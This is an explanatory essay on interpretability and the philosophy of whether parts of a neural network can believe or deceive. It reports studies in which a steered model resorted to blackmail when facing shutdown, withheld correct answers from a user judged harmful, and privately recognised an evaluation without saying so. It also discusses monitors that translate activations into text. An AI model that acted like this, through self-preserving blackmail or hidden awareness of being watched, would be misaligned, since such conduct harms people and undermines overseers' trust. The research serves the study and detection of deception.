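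Pluralism is plausible for compatible descriptions. We can correctly divide a table into a top and legs or into molecules. Pluralism is less plausible for rival descriptions, such as the two algorithms for three pairs, at least when researchers have trained a network to use one of them. That network's groups of neurons respond to copying as "P and Q" and "Q and R" should, and the other algorithm fits equally well only under a very flexible map.

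How strict we need to be also depends on which relation we are claiming. To say that a network instantiates an algorithm's causal structure, we have to state which maps we allow and show that the interventions match. To say that its parts compose the algorithm's steps, we also have to show that the parts carry out those steps on ordinary runs. The shortcut circuit instantiates the causal structure under a permissive choice of maps, but its parts don't compose the steps, because none of them ever compares the second pair.

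## Whether a part can believe, understand or deceive

Suppose researchers find a direction that is active whenever a language model writes something misleading, and they name it a "deception feature". The name could mean any of three things:

- The direction represents deception, so its activity stands for deception and the network uses it.
- Activity along the direction helps to cause deceptive output.
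- The direction itself deceives.

Few people would assert the last of these outright, but it is easy to imply it. Williams and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell called *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, whose title attributes knowledge to a state inside the model.

### Representing, causing and deceiving

A model that summarises a news story about fraud may well represent deception, but it deceives nobody by doing so. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that when a direction represents something that comes in degrees, such as redness, a high reading along it usually means that the scene is very red. The scene, not the direction, instantiates redness. When a direction represents a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the reading is usually more like the strength of the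 evidence that the text involves that thing. A high reading for deception could therefore mean that the user is lying, that a character in a story is lying, or that the model is about to mislead someone.

Features that represent the same thing can also have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a series of research notes from Anthropic, describe two features that each respond to the colour green and promote words for it. Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature fed mostly into later features for the colour codes that web designers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

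They then looked at several features related to desperation. In their test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the situation as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not. The others fed into features for merely discussing desperation. The label "desperation feature" would have fairly described what all of them represented, but it would not have predicted their different effects on the model's behaviour.

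The feature that led to blackmail didn't itself blackmail anyone, just as a bribe that leads a witness to lie doesn't itself lie. On the standard philosophical view that Williams and colleagues cite, to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. Lying usually requires a statement that the speaker doesn't believe. A direction makes no statements and has no audience. It contributes to a vector, and the whole network produces the text that someone might believe.

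### The mereological fallacy

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker have made a similar complaint about neuroscience. In a 2003 book, they criticised scientists who write that the brain thinks, knows or believes. They called the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, trace the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that saying the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves or builds. We can set out their argument in steps:

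1. It makes sense to say that something believes, knows or perceives only if that thing could behave in ways that would show it.
2. A brain can't behave in those ways. It can't answer a question, point at anything or look under a sofa for a cat.
3. So it makes no sense to say that a brain, or a part of one, believes something.
4. An animal can behave in those ways, and its brain is a part of it.
5. So anyone who says that the brain believes something ascribes to a part what makes sense only of the whole.

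Bennett and Hacker think the sentence "the brain believes things" can't be true or false. This is a stronger conclusion than that the sentence is false, in the way that "the cat is under the sofa" is false when the cat is in the garden.

Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, add that the mistake isn't strictly a fallacy, because a fallacy is an invalid argument and this is only a misapplied description. It can loosely be called one because it leads people into invalid arguments. The objection still allows parts to share some properties with the whole and to have some sensations. A leg can hurt and a head can itch. Bennett and Hacker also deny that the point depends on a contrast between minds and machines, since it holds for entirely mechanical processes too. A clock keeps time but none of its wheels does, and an aeroplane flies but its engines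 don't.

One objection targets the claim that the brain is a part of the thing that thinks. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) argues that brains are parts of human bodies but not clearly parts of persons, and the philosopher John Searle objected along the same lines. Bennett and Hacker answer that a brain is as much a part of a human being as an arm or a leg. That seems right, and the premise about behaviour is more doubtful, though Bennett and Hacker accept that an animal can be conscious without showing it. They require only that it be the kind of thing that *could* show it.

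The argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to neural networks. Bennett and Hacker think that ascribing beliefs to a computer is also a mistake, but not a mereological one, because the whole computer doesn't believe anything either. They compare computers to slide rules, which give us the results of calculations without calculating. They say that calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules, which computers lack. If they are right, it is as mistaken to say that a model deceives as to say that a direction inside it does. Only someone who accepts that a model could deceive can object that calling something a "deception feature" confuses the part with the whole.

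The comparison with a slide rule was easier to accept in 2006 than it is now. Bennett and Hacker say that a little girl believes, in a weak sense, that her father is a doctor, because she says so and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. Language models answer such questions too, and a model working as an agent can act on its answers, for example by opening the file it has just named. If behaviour is the test, this is some evidence that the model has beliefs in that weak sense, and no direction inside the model does anything comparable. Bennett and Hacker could still reply that the model doesn't grasp the concepts it uses, but that would make the dispute about understanding rather than about parts and wholes.

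Bennett and Hacker also argue that we can work out a tree's age from its rings without the tree containing a coded message about its age, because a code requires people who agree on how to write and read it. Using a probe to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true could be like counting rings. Interventions can also show that later parts of the network depend on the direction the probe uses. That is enough for representation in the sense that interpretability researchers need, though it doesn't meet Bennett and Hacker's stricter requirement.

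### Dennett's simpler abilities

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was one of their main targets. In *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), he agrees that nobody should ascribe full belief or pain to a part of the brain. But he suggests that part of a brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door a few feet ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her daddy is a doctor. He treats it as an experimental question whether parts of the brain do things that are strikingly like guessing or deciding.

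The strategy behind this is Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that Dennett applies it to parts of the brain by ascribing increasingly simple psychological abilities to them. This simplification matters because Gillett's homuncular objection applies to explanations that cite something with the ability they are supposed to explain. If each part does less than the whole it belongs to, the explanation eventually reaches parts so simple that we can describe them without psychological words.

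Bennett and Hacker are scathing about the claim that part of a brain "sort of" believes things. They ask whether such a part also has a sort of reason for a sort of action. By this standard, they say, the brain is sort of an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. A child who sort of believes something at least says things and points at things, as a believer does, but part of a brain does neither. They also deny that the idea explains anything, because being told that the hippocampus sort of remembers for a short while doesn't tell us how anyone remembers.

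This last complaint is the most important one, and neural networks are a good place to test it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, we may say that one path estimates the sum and another looks up its last digit. Both verbs usually describe people, but here they are shorthand for something more exact. Researchers can replace them with descriptions of which numbers activate a feature and which answers it promotes, and those descriptions correctly predicted what would happen when they changed the features. But if we said that the neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct "sort of judges" whether a statement is true, Bennett and Hacker's complaint would be fair, because we would add nothing to the finding that the neuron passes on what earlier layers have computed.

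Dennett's approach also suits some abilities better than others. Detecting, comparing and storing have simpler versions, so a part can do a little of each. Deceiving someone combines several things, including taking something to be true, aiming to make someone else believe otherwise, and saying or doing something to that end. A part that supplies only one of these does not deceive even a little.

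### Inferring from part to model, and back

Smit and Hacker's warning about invalid arguments also applies to inferring that a model has a property because one of its parts has it. This inference is reasonable for the phone and its chip, as long as the two are properly connected. It fails when the rest of the network can't use what the part supplies. GPT-2, for example, has the circle of days but usually gets the arithmetic wrong.

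The inference also fails when a part represents someone else's state. To write a story about a man who thinks that his wife is dead, a model may need an internal state that represents the man's belief. A researcher who found that state and concluded that the model believes the wife is dead would be attributing the man's belief to the model. Williams and colleagues note that jokes, fiction and role play involve false statements that aren't lies, so researchers who look for lies inside a model will often face this problem.

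The opposite argument is that a model lacks a property if none of its parts has it. This fails for properties that depend on how the parts are organised. A model can continue a repeated pattern although no attention head does so by itself, just as a plane can fly although its engine can't fly alone. If the argument worked for understanding, it would also show that people understand nothing, because no single nerve cell understands anything.

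A more cautious version of the argument does work. If no neuron or combination of neurons in a network varied with whether a statement is true, the network couldn't respond to its truth. But this claim is about all the parts together. In the thirteen-unit network, neither of the first two hidden units registered every case in which the objects differed, but the pair did. So a failed search for a single deception neuron is little evidence about the model. A failed search across many kinds of pattern would be stronger evidence, although no search can cover every pattern.

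### Features, links and circuits as kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz ask what it would take for a language model to understand something. They start from a common view in philosophy, that to understand is to grasp how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure:

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Structure inside the model |
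|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature |
| State of the world | Facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player | Links between features |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit |

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. It also affected what the model wrote. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

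It would be strange to conclude that the feature believed it was a bridge. The feature represented the bridge, and the model made the absurd statement. Beckmann and Queloz likewise ascribe conceptual understanding to the model, because the model has learned to bring these descriptions together. They also note that although a feature shows up in activations, the weights dispose parts of the model to become active. Without the earlier weights that lead from so many descriptions to the same direction, the direction would not connect them.

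The other kinds of understanding are even harder to attribute to a part. The fact that Jordan plays basketball is stored as a link between the Jordan feature and the basketball feature, so neither feature contains it. A rule may involve an entire circuit. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for understanding of this kind includes grokking, in which a model that seems to have only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. The model usually becomes simpler inside at about the same time, as though it had replaced memorised answers with a rule.

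A model that has such a circuit may not use it for every question the rule covers. Beckmann and Queloz stress that memorised phrases and crude shortcuts persist alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. A model could have a circuit for addition and still recall "two plus two is four" as a familiar phrase. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task, rather than whether language models understand in general. If a circuit follows a rule, the model understands the rule at most in the tasks where it uses that circuit.

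This probably wouldn't satisfy Bennett and Hacker, who regard knowledge and understanding as abilities that someone shows in what they do. But behaviour alone isn't enough to establish understanding. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. However well Blockhead converses, the way it works is a good reason to deny that it understands anything. Internal workings aren't enough either, since a perfect circuit for addition that never affected a model's answers would be no reason to say that the model understands addition. We need evidence about both behaviour and internal workings, and both are evidence about the model as a whole.

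### Deception as a property of the model

He et al. list questions about deception at each of Marr's three levels. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system, what purpose deception serves in its behaviour, and what determines whether it lies. At the level of algorithm and representation, they would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how the two combine to produce an answer. At the level of implementation, they would ask whether these representations are in particular parts of the network or spread throughout it.

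He et al. observed in 2024 that most research had addressed implementation, and that the computational level, which may matter most, was relatively neglected. Searching for a deception feature repeats this neglect if nobody has first said what would count as deception. That question is about what the whole system does, so locating something inside the network can't answer it.

In an experiment on withheld answers, published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model got every question right. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

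Guessing would give about the same score, and a model that always chose the wrong answer would score zero. So the average alone can't show whether the threat of harm made the model guess or made it choose the wrong answer about half the time. The researchers looked for the cause in the model's internal features. When an attention head matches tokens, the current token supplies a "query" and each earlier token a "key". Features for harm on the key side interacted with features for refusal on the query side, which reduced the relevant heads' attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, or 120 questions.

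One feature therefore had a very large effect, but only in combination with the harm features and the heads that compare the two. Together they compose the withholding. It would also be misleading to call the refusal feature a deception feature, because the same activity in the same part can contribute to honest or misleading behaviour, depending on what the model writes. An open refusal deceives nobody, but here the model could mislead the user by naming a wrong answer instead of declining to give one.

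The recovery to 93% shows that the model could still reach the correct answers despite the threat, but not that it had them in mind and hid them. If the heads never retrieved the correct answer, the model may have been more like someone who avoids looking than someone who looks and then lies. To show deception, researchers would need to find that the model represented the correct answer on the run where it gave the wrong one, and that this representation helped it choose the wrong one. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues themselves ask whether the model still represents the right answer and whether the behaviour is "genuinely strategic."

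Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits. The first hides dangerous abilities from regulators, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A search for concealed information might flag all three. To determine which circuits deceive anyone and which are objectionable, researchers would have to look at what the model tells people and what those people are entitled to know.

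### Translating activity into text

If deception is a property of the whole model, researchers may not need to understand every part before looking for it. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks. That aim had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was turning out to be more practical. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

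Part of the reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people learn less from its written reasoning. Investigations of bad behaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate activations into text. One copy of the model being studied learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy learns to turn the description back into the vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed vector is close to the original. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they did become more informative as training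 went on. They could reveal, for example, what the model had inferred about a user's gender or occupation.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was undergoing an evaluation. They ascribe the belief to Claude rather than to the vector, as Bennett and Hacker would require if they allowed that computers could have beliefs at all. But the description comes from a vector, so the inference to what the model believes still needs support. Williams and colleagues cite the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who hold that a state counts as a belief only if it leads the system to behave accordingly. If Claude believed that it was being tested, changing the signs of a test should change its behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases with other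 methods, including varied prompts.

Such checks are useful because the two copies learn together and could develop wording that lets one recover the vector but misleads a human reader. Bennett and Hacker said that a code exists only where the writer and the reader agree on its conventions. The two copies come close to meeting that condition, but their conventions may not match ours.

Anthropic already runs some monitors on its models that are based on tools of this kind. According to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translated thought is therefore closer to a lead than to proof, and researchers still have to find out whether the model acts on it.
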